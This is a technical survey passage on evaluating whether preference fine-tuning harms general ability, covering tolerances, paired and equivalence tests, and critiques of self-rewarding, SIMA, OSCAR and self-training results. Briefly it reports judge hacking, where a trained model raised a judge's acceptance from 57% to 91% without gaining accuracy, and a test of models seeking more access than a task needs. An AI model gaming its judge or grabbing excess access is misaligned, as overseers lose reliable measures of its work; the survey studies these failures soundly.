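A training loop can pass every check on its judging and still produce a model that has got worse at arithmetic, because those checks don't test arithmetic. Papers on fine-tuning often cover general ability with one table of benchmark scores and one sentence saying it was kept. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) concludes that its training "does not come at the cost of general capability". In the accompanying table, one version of the training lowers an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's MMLU score from 69.6% to 61.8%. Whether this 7.8-point drop counts as a loss of general capability depends on how large a drop one will accept, and it is best to set that limit before seeing the scores.

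### Loss and tolerance

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define the loss of general ability as the reference model's average score minus the trained model's:

$$F = C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta), \qquad C(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi),$$

where $c_k$ is the score on test $k$ and $K$ is the number of tests. A positive $F$ is a loss.

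The definition is sound, but the average can hide large changes in individual scores. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on small subsets of a public preference dataset, which they picked by various methods. The table shows the changes for two of these methods: Selective DPO on pairs about helpfulness and OGS on pairs about harmlessness.

| Test | Starting score | Change, Selective DPO | Change, OGS |
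|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.8 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | 83.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.9 | −5.6 | −1.1 |
| HumanEval (Python code) | 66.5 | −6.7 | +1.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.6 | −12.5 | −6.9 |
| Average | 76.9 | −5.2 | −1.6 |

MMLU alone would have shown a loss of about one point in both cases. The OGS average would stay within a 2-point limit on losses, although the model lost 6.9 points on IFEval. In an average over $K$ tests, a loss of $d$ points on one test lowers the average by only $d/K$, so a 30-point loss on one of ten tests lowers it by 3 points. Adding tests whose scores never change makes the average loss smaller still, so any method looks safer.

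Each test needs its own tolerance, which is the largest change the developer will accept. A fall of 5 points from a score of 60% adds an eighth to the number of errors, but the same fall from 98% more than triples them, which matters if another program uses the model's output.

### Which tests to run

*TokenRatio* (2026), which proposes a variant of preference training, tests general ability on six standard benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. This selection is typical, but it omits several abilities that preference training could easily disturb.

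| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU |
| Reasoning | ARC-Challenge |
| Mathematics | GSM8K |
| Code | HumanEval, which runs each program against unit tests |
| Following instructions | IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, such as a word limit |
| Exact formats | Tool calls, labels or JSON from the developer's own applications |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound dangerous |
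| Calibration | The model's confidence compared with its accuracy |
| Diversity | Several sampled answers to each prompt |

A test of refusals needs both harmful and harmless requests, since a model can become too compliant or, as with the human-written refusals in the *Index SLM Technical Report*, too cautious. It also needs enough requests to distinguish a real change from noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87% to 79%, but with only 35 requests this was within the noise. The smallest change that set could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison.

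A model that can write out its reasoning before answering should be tested with reasoning on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, then tested whether the model would seek more resources or access than a task needed. With reasoning on, it did about as well as the model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often.

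A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. To measure this, a developer can sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and average confidence. Ordinary accuracy can miss a change here entirely. The sharpening that Fu and colleagues analyse, for example, raises a model's confidence without changing its most probable answer, so a test that records only that answer gives the same score after every round.

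The diversity of a model's answers can also fall unnoticed. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on a judge's verdicts. For two of them, accuracy on sampled answers rose by 13 and 23 points, while accuracy with greedy decoding rose by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, and neither of these smaller gains was distinguishable from zero. The samples had mostly converged on the answers that were already most likely. In a self-rewarding loop, this loss of diversity also harms the next round, which needs candidate answers that differ. Counting the distinct final answers among ten samples per question can detect the loss with little compute.

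Scores can also fall because a model has changed how it writes its answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuning a model to reason in Greek lowered scores on nine Greek benchmarks by 7.3 points, and a little further training on answer formats recovered 4.1 of those points. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) avoids the problem on GSM8K by accepting the right final number in any format. Reporting a strict score as well is safer, because a program that needs a particular format will fail on a correct answer in another one.

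### Why a win rate is not enough

A win rate on a test such as AlpacaEval 2 depends on which answers a judge model prefers, and the judge has no answer key to check them against. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that such preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and that judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, lists four biases to watch for (position, length, style and self-preference), and a length-corrected win rate addresses only length.

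A model can therefore score higher with a judge without scoring higher on tests of general ability. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the DPO setting with the highest win rate averaged 1.5% lower on general benchmarks than the paper's own method. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a judge's acceptance of answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% with no detectable gain in accuracy.

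Even an unbiased judge evaluates only responses to the prompts in the test, so a win rate on requests for advice and explanations does not measure whether the model can still do other tasks, such as picking one of five labels.

### The starting checkpoint as baseline

The right baseline is the exact weights from which preference training began. Using the original pretrained model instead would mix in the effects of supervised fine-tuning, and using someone else's model would mix in all the other differences between that model and the one being tested.

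The starting checkpoint and the trained model should run on the same machine, with the same software, prompts and numerical precision. Published scores for the starting checkpoint are not a suitable baseline, because evaluation set-ups differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* warns of resulting differences of 1 to 2 points between published figures and its own measurements. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged Llama model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%, and the score on one benchmark moved by half a point. Rounding errors in the arithmetic are enough to cause these changes.

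When training runs for several rounds, each new model also needs to be compared with the model from before the first round. If the test allows a loss of 2 points from the previous round, four rounds that each lose 1.5 points would all pass, even though the total loss is 6 points.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

A benchmark is a sample of the questions one might have asked. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

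$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 70% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 67% to 73%. With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.6 points. HumanEval has 164 questions, and the 6.7-point fall in the first table amounts to 11 of them. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 5.3 points, so the fall could easily be chance.

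Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on DROP was three times as large when questions were grouped by passage as when they were treated as independent.

Fortunately, the two models answer the same questions, and a paired comparison makes use of this. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the starting model gets right and $c$ the number that only the trained model gets right. Then

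$$\Delta = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Gemma model fell from 84 to 67 correct answers out of 100 after fine-tuning. It missed 21 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 4 it had previously missed. The standard error of the drop is 4.7 points if the answers are paired by question and 6.0 if they are not. If an answer were equally likely to change in either direction, 21 or more of the 25 changes would be from right to wrong only about once in 2,200 times.

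That calculation is a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend. On about 25,000 questions, it detected a loss of 0.8 points in a compressed Llama model. Another compressed version switched nearly as many answers, about 9%, but had no overall loss because its gains and losses balanced. The number of switched answers alone is therefore a poor indicator of lost ability.

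When a model is tested on many benchmarks, its worst result often looks bad by chance. The "max drop" test accounts for this. For each benchmark, it computes $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$, where $b$ is the number of questions only the original model answers correctly and $c$ is the number only the trained model answers correctly. It takes the largest value across benchmarks, then simulates models with no real change and counts how often their largest value is at least as high.

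A model's sampled answers also vary from run to run, which adds a second source of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that the scores of two typical models on HumanEval must differ by 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 in a paired one. Averaging several answers per question lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. But repeating the same test does not reveal the error from the choice of questions.

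Two training runs on the same pairs can produce noticeably different models if they use different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. Showing that a *method* preserves ability therefore requires runs with several seeds, although someone who wants to release one particular model can test that model alone. If the model made the pairs itself, each run should repeat the sampling and judging as well as the DPO.

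### Why "no significant difference" does not show that ability was kept

A significance test checks whether the data rule out a change of zero. Data from only a few questions rule out almost nothing, so the easiest way to find "no significant loss" is to use few questions. In an equivalence test, the burden of proof is on the developer, who fixes a tolerance $\delta$ in advance and claims that ability was kept only if the data rule out every change larger than $\delta$.

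The usual equivalence test is called TOST, for two one-sided tests. One test has to reject a loss of $\delta$ or more, and the other a gain of $\delta$ or more, each at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side, to lie between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. A developer who doesn't mind gains can check only the lower end.

Some invented results show how the two kinds of test differ, with a tolerance of 3 points.

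| Change | 90% interval | Loss detected? | Shown to be within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −4.5 to +2.5 | No | No |
| −1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| −6.0 | −8.0 to −4.0 | Yes | No |

Papers tend to report the first row as "preserved". The second row looks worse but is much better evidence that ability has been kept. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, contains real examples of the second row. Four models scored detectably differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the tolerance of 10.

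The tolerance determines how many questions a test needs. If nothing has really changed and a share $f$ of answers switch between right and wrong, an 80% chance of passing requires about

$$n \approx \frac{8.6\,f}{\delta^2}.$$

If a tenth of answers switch between right and wrong, a test needs about 340 questions for a tolerance of 5 points and about 2,100 for a tolerance of 2 points. HumanEval has 164 questions, which is enough for a tolerance of only about 7 points unless the developer averages several answers to each question.

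### A model case

Ye Yuan, an independent researcher, put most of this into practice in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026). (A different Yuan led the self-rewarding study.) The model was Qwen3.5-4B, and the baseline was a checkpoint that Ye Yuan had already fine-tuned on questions about company filings with the US financial regulator.

Yuan then trained it with DPO on 549 preference pairs. In 378 of them, the chosen answer was a long analysis, and the rejected one was a shortened copy without its figures, dates and section references. In the other 171, the chosen answer called the right software tool, and the rejected one called a wrong tool. The loss averaged log-probabilities over tokens, so length alone could not decide a pair, and an extra term kept the chosen answers probable. LoRA adjusted only 0.034% of the model's parameters. Yuan ran the training with eight seeds, for 180 updates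 each.

There were three tasks with 160 questions each:

- **Extraction.** Find the company's stock symbol, the section and the filing date in a passage, and return them as JSON, a structured text format.
- **Tool calls.** Write a call to the right tool, also in JSON.
- **Routing.** Reply with one of five fixed labels that says what kind of request it is.

Yuan set the tolerance at 5 points, or 8 questions out of 160, before the main experiment. A task passed only if two 90% intervals both lay within this tolerance, one allowing for variation between seeds and the other for the choice of questions. At least seven of the eight seeds also had to be within 5 points.

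| | Extraction | Tool calls | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 97.50% | 98.75% | 93.75% |
| After DPO, average of eight seeds | 96.95% | 95.23% | 63.59% |
| Change in points | −0.55 | −3.52 | −30.16 |
| Interval across seeds | −2.07 to +0.98 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −35.65 to −24.66 |
| Interval across questions | −1.80 to +0.86 | −5.31 to −1.95 | −34.92 to −25.47 |
| Seeds within 5 points | 8 | 7 | 0 |
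| Verdict | Kept | Not shown to be kept | Lost |

The tool-call result shows why the second interval is worth calculating. The task would have passed on the seeds alone, but the 45 new errors fell on just 17 questions, and five of those questions accounted for 28 of the errors. A different set of questions might therefore have given a loss of more than 5 points. Some of the pairs were also meant to teach tool calls, while none were meant to teach extraction or routing, so only those two tasks measure general ability by the definition used here.

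For routing, the loss varied from 16.9 points with one seed to 45.0 with another, so a team with a single run could have reported either figure. Yuan also tested copies saved during training, which had two separate faults. Partway through, the model invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2" in 20% of its replies. By the end this had fallen to 11%, while the share of replies with a valid but wrong label had risen from 15% early in training to 26%.

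In a pilot run, a scoring error made accuracy appear to fall to 55.0% partway through training. The scoring program required an exact match, and the model had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Of the 72 answers marked wrong, 69 differed from the key only in this way, and accepting them raised the score to 98.1%. Across all eight seeds, the same correction raised the average at that stage from 61.6% to 98.8%. Yuan set the new scoring rule before the main experiment. Two of the eight seeds repeated pilot runs, but leaving them out changes none of the conclusions.

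The corrected score measures whether the model can still find the information, but it is less reassuring for someone whose software needs the exact answer "Item 1". At the end of training, about 9% of extraction answers were still right only under the lenient rule, so strict accuracy was about 88%.

The study covers only one small model, light fine-tuning and three structured tasks from one field. At least half the extraction questions involved a company and section that also appeared in the preference data, which may have helped preserve that skill. GPT-4o-mini generated the answers in the style pairs, and the wrong tools were substituted at random. The model being trained did not judge any of the pairs, so the results don't show how training on a model's own judgments affects its general ability. They also don't identify the cause of the damage, although nearly all of the growth in the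 DPO margin came from making rejected answers less probable.

### A test plan for a small team

1. Before training, choose one test for each ability in the list above, and write down its scoring rule and tolerance. A tolerance of 5 points is a reasonable start for broad benchmarks. Formats that other software depends on need a stricter one.
2. Decide how many questions to use. If nine tests each have an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed, all nine will pass only about 13% of the time. With a tenth of answers switching, about 630 questions per test raise each chance to 98% at a tolerance of 5 points. A tolerance of 3 points takes about 1,750.
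3. Run the starting checkpoint twice, with the software and settings that the trained models will use. The difference between the two runs shows how much scores move when nothing has changed.
4. Train with at least three seeds, and preferably five. If seeds vary as much as they did on Yuan's extraction task, three give a 90% interval of about 3.8 points either way, five give 2.2 and eight give 1.5.
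5. Test every trained model and at least one copy from the middle of training. Keep the result for each question as well as the total.
6. Read 50 answers per test that were right before training and are wrong now, and separate wrong content from wrong format. If this exposes a scoring fault, correct the rule and rescore every model, including the starting checkpoint.
7. Calculate the paired change and its 90% interval for each test, grouping related questions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does paired and grouped comparisons, and Kübler and colleagues provide a script for their tests that works with a widely used evaluation program, the LM Evaluation Harness.
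8. Report each test by name as kept, lost or undecided. "Undecided" means that the interval crosses the limit of the tolerance, and the remedy is more questions or more seeds, depending on which contributes more of the uncertainty.

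## What the experiments found on targeted skills and general ability

The best-known claim that a model can train on its own judgements without getting worse at other things comes from Yuan and colleagues in 2024. They reported losses on most standard benchmarks for their self-rewarding models, although they wrote in a heading that the models "did not lose ability". Later studies used newer models and sometimes better tests, but many also took some of their labels from outside the model, which makes the effect of self-judging harder to isolate.

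### Self-rewarding models

The models improved at following instructions, which was the targeted skill. Over the two rounds of DPO, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% for M1 to 20.44% for M3. On 256 other prompts, GPT-4 preferred M2's answers to M1's in 55.5% of comparisons and M1's in 11.7%, with the rest tied. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they too favoured the later models more strongly. Longer answers may partly explain all these results.

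The training improved mathematics little. In the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate did not rise for mathematics and logical reasoning, though only 52 of the 805 prompts tested these skills. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the average rose from 3.83 to 4.17 for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and from 8.55 to 9.10 for the other subjects. On reasoning alone, M3 scored 4.80, below the 5.30 of the model fine-tuned only to answer. These MT-Bench differences are weak evidence because each category has only ten questions. The researchers conclude that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has.

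The nine standard benchmarks are a better test of general ability, because they have answer keys and far more questions. The paper gives no error margins, so the 95% margins in the table, which apply to the change in score, were calculated from the usual public size of each test set. They treat the two scores as independent.

| Test | Questions | M1 | M3 | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
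| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2,376 | 78.14 | 72.35 | −5.79 | ±2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 1,172 | 57.51 | 53.13 | −4.38 | ±4.0 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 1,954 | 53.02 | 49.28 | −3.74 | ±3.1 |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory) | 3,610 | 35.48 | 31.86 | −3.62 | ±2.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 60.27 | 57.70 | −2.57 | ±3.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 82.92 | 80.79 | −2.13 | ±2.5 |
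| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 10,042 | 84.99 | 83.29 | −1.70 | ±1.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 14,042 | 69.34 | 69.37 | +0.03 | ±1.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 57.60 | 58.40 | +0.80 | ±6.1 |

Seven of the nine scores fell, each of them in both rounds. Five of the losses are larger than their margins of error, and three of those (ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and Natural Questions) remain significant after correcting for nine tests. A paired comparison would probably narrow the margins, and it would detect the GSM8K loss if fewer than about 23% of answers had switched between right and wrong. MMLU is the only test on which the figures rule out a loss of 2 points, so anyone who checked only MMLU would have agreed with the heading.

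The researchers compared M3 with the original Llama 2 and with the model fine-tuned only to answer, and described most scores as roughly similar. These comparisons hide some of the damage from DPO. On Natural Questions, for example, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 2's score by 10.2 points and DPO then lowered it by 3.6, which left M3 6.6 points above Llama 2.

The researchers have a reasonable defence of some of the losses. On at least five of the tests, including ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, they counted the listed option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, instead of having it write one. DPO changes the probabilities the model assigns to different kinds of text, so it could lower these scores without making the model less able to answer when asked. This doesn't explain the losses on GSM8K and Natural Questions, which require a written answer. Both are scored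 by exact match, though, and M3 had learned to write much longer answers. Rescoring them with a rule that accepts the right answer in any wording would show how much of the loss was due to format.

The researchers also say losses could be expected because their prompts came from, or imitated, a dataset of requests to an assistant, which has little to do with these benchmarks. They cite the alignment tax in InstructGPT as a precedent and propose adding prompts from a wider range of datasets. They ran the procedure in only one setting and did no safety evaluation.

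### Describing images without inventing objects

SIMA's results look better, although its critic used a reference answer. The table shows Wang and colleagues' main targeted measure, the share of captions with an invented object, followed by their nine broader tests. The third column is for the variant that used the reference answer as the chosen answer and the model's own as the rejected one. Lower is better only in the first row.

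| Test | 7B before | 7B, SIMA | 7B, reference answer chosen | 13B before | 13B, one epoch | 13B, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented objects (%) | 50.8 | 40.9 | 47.3 | 48.6 | 45.8 | 45.9 |
| LLaVA in the Wild | 63.4 | 66.1 | 64.7 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 66.0 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.1 | 67.4 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| MME, perception | 1506.4 | 1507.7 | 1510.8 | 1531.1 | 1538.1 | 1529.2 |
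| MME, cognition | 355.7 | 379.3 | 365.0 | 296.1 | 298.6 | 291.4 |
| MMBench | 64.3 | 64.9 | 64.6 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 68.3 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 35.9 |
| SEED-Bench | 58.6 | 60.6 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| VizWiz | 50.0 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 54.9 |

All nine broader scores rose for the 7B model, but some of the gains are tiny. TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, rose by 0.3 points, and MME perception by 1.3 out of a possible 2,000. LLaVA in the Wild has only 60 questions, so its 2.7-point rise is weak evidence. The 2-point gain on SEED-Bench is stronger evidence, because with 19,000 questions it is about four standard errors. The 13B model's TextVQA score fell by 0.1 points, which is no evidence of harm but contradicts the abstract's claim of improvement on every benchmark.

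Self-judging explains little of the broader improvement. SIMA gained 2.0 points on SEED-Bench and 4.4 on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The variant that used the reference answer as the chosen one gained 1.8 and 3.8. Two earlier methods that used GPT to rewrite answers or insert errors did about as well on both tests, so several kinds of preference training evidently help this model with such questions. The model's own pairs made a clear difference on invented objects, where SIMA cut the rate by 9.9 points and the variant by 3.5.

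The researchers stopped training the 13B model after one epoch because of overfitting, which the last column shows. After three epochs, the model still invented fewer objects than before training, but five of its nine broader scores had dropped below their starting values, though each drop is small enough to be noise. The targeted measure barely changed between one epoch and three, so a developer who watched only that measure would have missed the drops elsewhere.

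All 14 of SIMA's tests involve images, but the training also changed the weights of the language model inside LLaVA, which a user might ask to write an email or solve an equation without an image. Wang and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether SIMA kept the model's language-only abilities.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, cut invented objects much further. (A different Chen led the study of implicit rewards.) Their method, OSCAR, still uses LLaVA-1.5, but it has the model check single sentences instead of comparing whole answers:

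1. The model writes a caption sentence by sentence and explores several continuations at each point, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs.
2. After each sentence, the same model answers whether the sentence mentions an object that is not in the image. The probability of "No" becomes the sentence's score.
3. A complete caption gets no further credit if it names an object missing from the dataset's list for that image. Otherwise the model grades its logic, fluency and redundancy from 0 to 10.
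4. The captions with the highest and lowest total values form a pair, and so do the best and worst continuations at each point if their values differ enough.

Each round produced 120,000 pairs for DPO. The table compares the models before training and after three rounds.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object | 49.0% | 27.6% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
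| Real objects that the captions mention | 49.6% | 45.7% | 50.9% | 47.6% |
| Yes-or-no questions about objects (POPE) | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 87.3 |
| Combined vision and language skills (MM-Vet) | 32.5 | 34.6 | 37.6 | 36.5 |

The researchers cite the increase in the 7B model's MM-Vet score as evidence that reducing hallucinations did not lower response quality. By the same reasoning, the decrease in the 13B model's score would be evidence that it did. MM-Vet has 218 questions, so the standard error of either change is about 4.5 points if the two scores are independent, which is too large for the test to show whether response quality fell.

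The second row is more informative. A model can invent fewer objects by mentioning fewer objects overall, and the trained models did leave out more of the real objects. But this explains only part of the improvement. For the 7B model, coverage of real objects fell by about 8% of its starting value, while the share of captions with an invented object fell by 44%. SIMA may have had a similar side effect. In both before-and-after examples that Wang and colleagues print, the later caption is shorter and names fewer things.

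OSCAR also shows how much outside labels can matter. After one round with the 7B model, the sentence checks alone, which need no outside information, reduced the share of captions with invented objects from 49.0% to 45.6%. The caption score alone, which depends on the dataset's object list, reduced it to 44.0%, and the two together reduced it to 32.0%. The sentence checks alone therefore achieved a fifth of the combined improvement, although they helped far more when used with the caption score.

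In another experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on 10,000 chosen captions from OSCAR without using any rejected ones. On AMBER, a hallucination test, the share of its answers containing a hallucination fell from 31.2% to 15.4%, slightly lower than the 17.2% after three rounds of DPO. Fine-tuning on descriptions from a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, roughly doubled the original share to 62.7%. The researchers argue that the stronger model described details LLaVA could not see, which taught LLaVA to guess. Longer descriptions may also have contributed, since they give a model more chances to make at least one mistake.

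Their comparison table could mislead anyone ranking these methods, because its MM-Vet scores for SIMA and the untrained model probably come from different evaluation set-ups. The table lists SIMA at 31.6, below the untrained model's 32.5. But 31.6 is also SIMA's score in Wang and colleagues' own paper, where the untrained model scored 30.5.

### Training newer image models to judge

Two studies of image-and-text models train the judge instead. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) has a model create pairs of answers whose relative quality is known from how it made them. The model then judges each pair and trains on its reasoning and verdict when the verdict matches the known ranking. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-11B on VL-RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, from 0.38 to 0.51. The original score was worse than random guessing between two answers, and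 even the improved judge would give many wrong labels. These scores measure only judging, not whether the model answers questions any better.

*LLaVA-Critic-R1* reports that reinforcement learning on judging tasks also improved a model's own answers on a wide range of other tasks. The labels came from outside the model, so the result doesn't show that a model can supply its own training signal.

The self-rewarding study may show the same effect. Before any DPO, the model fine-tuned only to answer scored 50.72% on GSM8K, and M1, which had also trained on the judging examples, scored 60.27%, a difference of about five standard errors. The judging examples contained written reasoning, which may have made the model more likely to work through a problem before answering. If so, this preliminary training improved the model's mathematics, while the two rounds of training on self-judged pairs lowered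 its score.

### Recent results for text models

Later self-judged loops have produced larger gains on the targeted skill, but not reliably. Meta-rewarding, for example, raised the win rate from 25.5% to 39.4%. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, three of the four models gave more safe answers after three rounds, but the fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, collapsed. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of safe answers rose from 86.6% to 88.8% in the first round, then more slowly to 89.8% and 90.1%. The paper's main results cover only the task used in training, so they don't show how the successful runs affected other abilities.

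*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, October 2026) did test abilities outside the targeted skills. The study trained two small models from Google's Gemma 4 family on questions the models wrote themselves. Its method uses neither preference pairs nor DPO, so it is evidence about self-training in general, not about training on preference pairs a model has judged itself.

Given only a topic such as "Abstract Algebra", the model writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. The researchers keep the question if the model reaches the same answer again without seeing its notes, and again after rewording the question. They discard it if the model already gives that answer every time. Two copies of the model then take part in training. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher, a running average of the student's past weights, reads the student's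 answer token by token, but it can also see the notes. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\Big)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_\phi$ the teacher, $x$ the question, $z$ the notes and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before token $t$. $D$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. This loss gives the student a target at every token, whereas a DPO pair only shows which of two whole answers is preferred.

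Training raised the smaller model's MMLU score from 37.5% to 47.7% when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. With reasoning, it already scored 69.9%, and training added only 1.2 points. The large gain was therefore in a mode where the model had been scoring well below what it could already do. On GSM8K, which the researchers tested only with reasoning, the score rose from 72.7% to 80.9%.

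The researchers trained the smaller model on topics from two or three benchmarks at once, then tested it on four benchmarks that none of those topics targeted. The first row gives the starting scores, and the other rows give the changes in points.

| Topics in training | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | MATH-500 | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.8 | 39.1 | 56.5 | 50.0 | 43.6 |
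| MMLU and HellaSwag | +1.5 | +5.8 | −8.5 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| HellaSwag and GSM8K | +2.5 | +3.9 | −0.7 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| MMLU and GSM8K | 0.0 | +5.4 | +7.6 | +2.7 | +3.9 |
| All three | +0.5 | +6.2 | −4.9 | +1.2 | +0.8 |

Sick and colleagues state in the abstract that the model retains its capabilities in subjects it did not train on, and every average in the table rose. But the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell in three of the four cases. A change of about 6 points on that test is distinguishable from chance, so the loss of 8.5 and the gain of 7.6 are probably real, while the loss of 4.9 is uncertain. Sick and colleagues call retention in the last case mixed. The score fell with all three mixtures that included HellaSwag topics and rose with the one that did not. HellaSwag asks for the likely continuation of an everyday scene, a very different task from competition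 mathematics. That difference may explain the lower scores, but one result per mixture is too little to establish the cause.

Two of the other tests, Winogrande and GPQA, could hardly have shown a loss, because the model started at or near the score that guessing would give. It started at 50.0% on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell which of two things a sentence refers to, and only 3.8 points above chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The remaining tests were ARC-Challenge, where the score rose every time, and MATH-500, where it usually fell.

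In another experiment, the researchers switched off their filters and replaced 75% of the self-written answers with wrong ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers lowered the model's MMLU score to 33.1%. The self-training method still reached 40.8%, compared with 42.7% when no answers were replaced. In that method the answer is a hint that only partly determines the teacher's output, whereas DPO trains on a self-label as if it were certain.

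The method also works with images. After training on unlabelled photographs, the smaller model's score rose from 49.1% to 56.0% on VQAv2, a test of questions about images, and from 82.2 to 84.6 on POPE, a test of recognising whether a given object is present. The training topics included counting and locating objects, which is close to what both tests measure, so the gains are weak evidence about the model's other abilities.

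### When accuracy rises and something else falls

A benchmark score can improve while the model becomes narrower. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, call this self-improvement reversal. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming, for up to five rounds. In each round, the model wrote 50 answers to every question. For DPO, the researchers paired correct answers with wrong ones, and for comparison they also fine-tuned on the correct answers alone. The models did not judge their own answers. An answer key decided which were correct, so wrong labels can't explain the narrowing.

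Repeated DPO raised Mistral-7B's scores on the targeted skills, from 61.8% to 71.0% on GSM8K and by smaller amounts in harder mathematics and programming. After four or five rounds, scores generally levelled off or fell slightly.

The researchers then took the test questions that the trained Mistral got right and the starting model had got wrong, and let the starting model try each one up to 64 times. It nearly always found the right answer at least once. They conclude that training had hardly taught the model to solve new problems and had mainly made it pick the right answer more often from those it could already produce. This fits the account of self-rewarding as sharpening.

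The evidence is stronger for GSM8K than for the common-sense questions. The common-sense questions have five options, so random guessing would almost certainly produce the right answer at least once in 64 tries. A GSM8K problem requires a number, which is much harder to guess, though a model can still reach it through faulty reasoning.

Diversity fell with every method. The researchers measured it by the variety of word sequences in the 50 answers, the answers' similarity in meaning, and, for GSM8K, the number of different equations. Both correct and wrong answers became more alike from round to round. DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than fine-tuning did. This loss may not matter to someone who needs one right answer, but it matters for creative work.

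To test transfer, the researchers trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Fine-tuning on correct answers lowered accuracy, as did alternating it with DPO. DPO alone raised it. The researchers still count the DPO result as a partial reversal, because the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened. If $a_1$ and $a_5$ are the accuracies on the easiest and hardest levels, they define the gap as

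$$\frac{a_1 - a_5}{a_1}.$$

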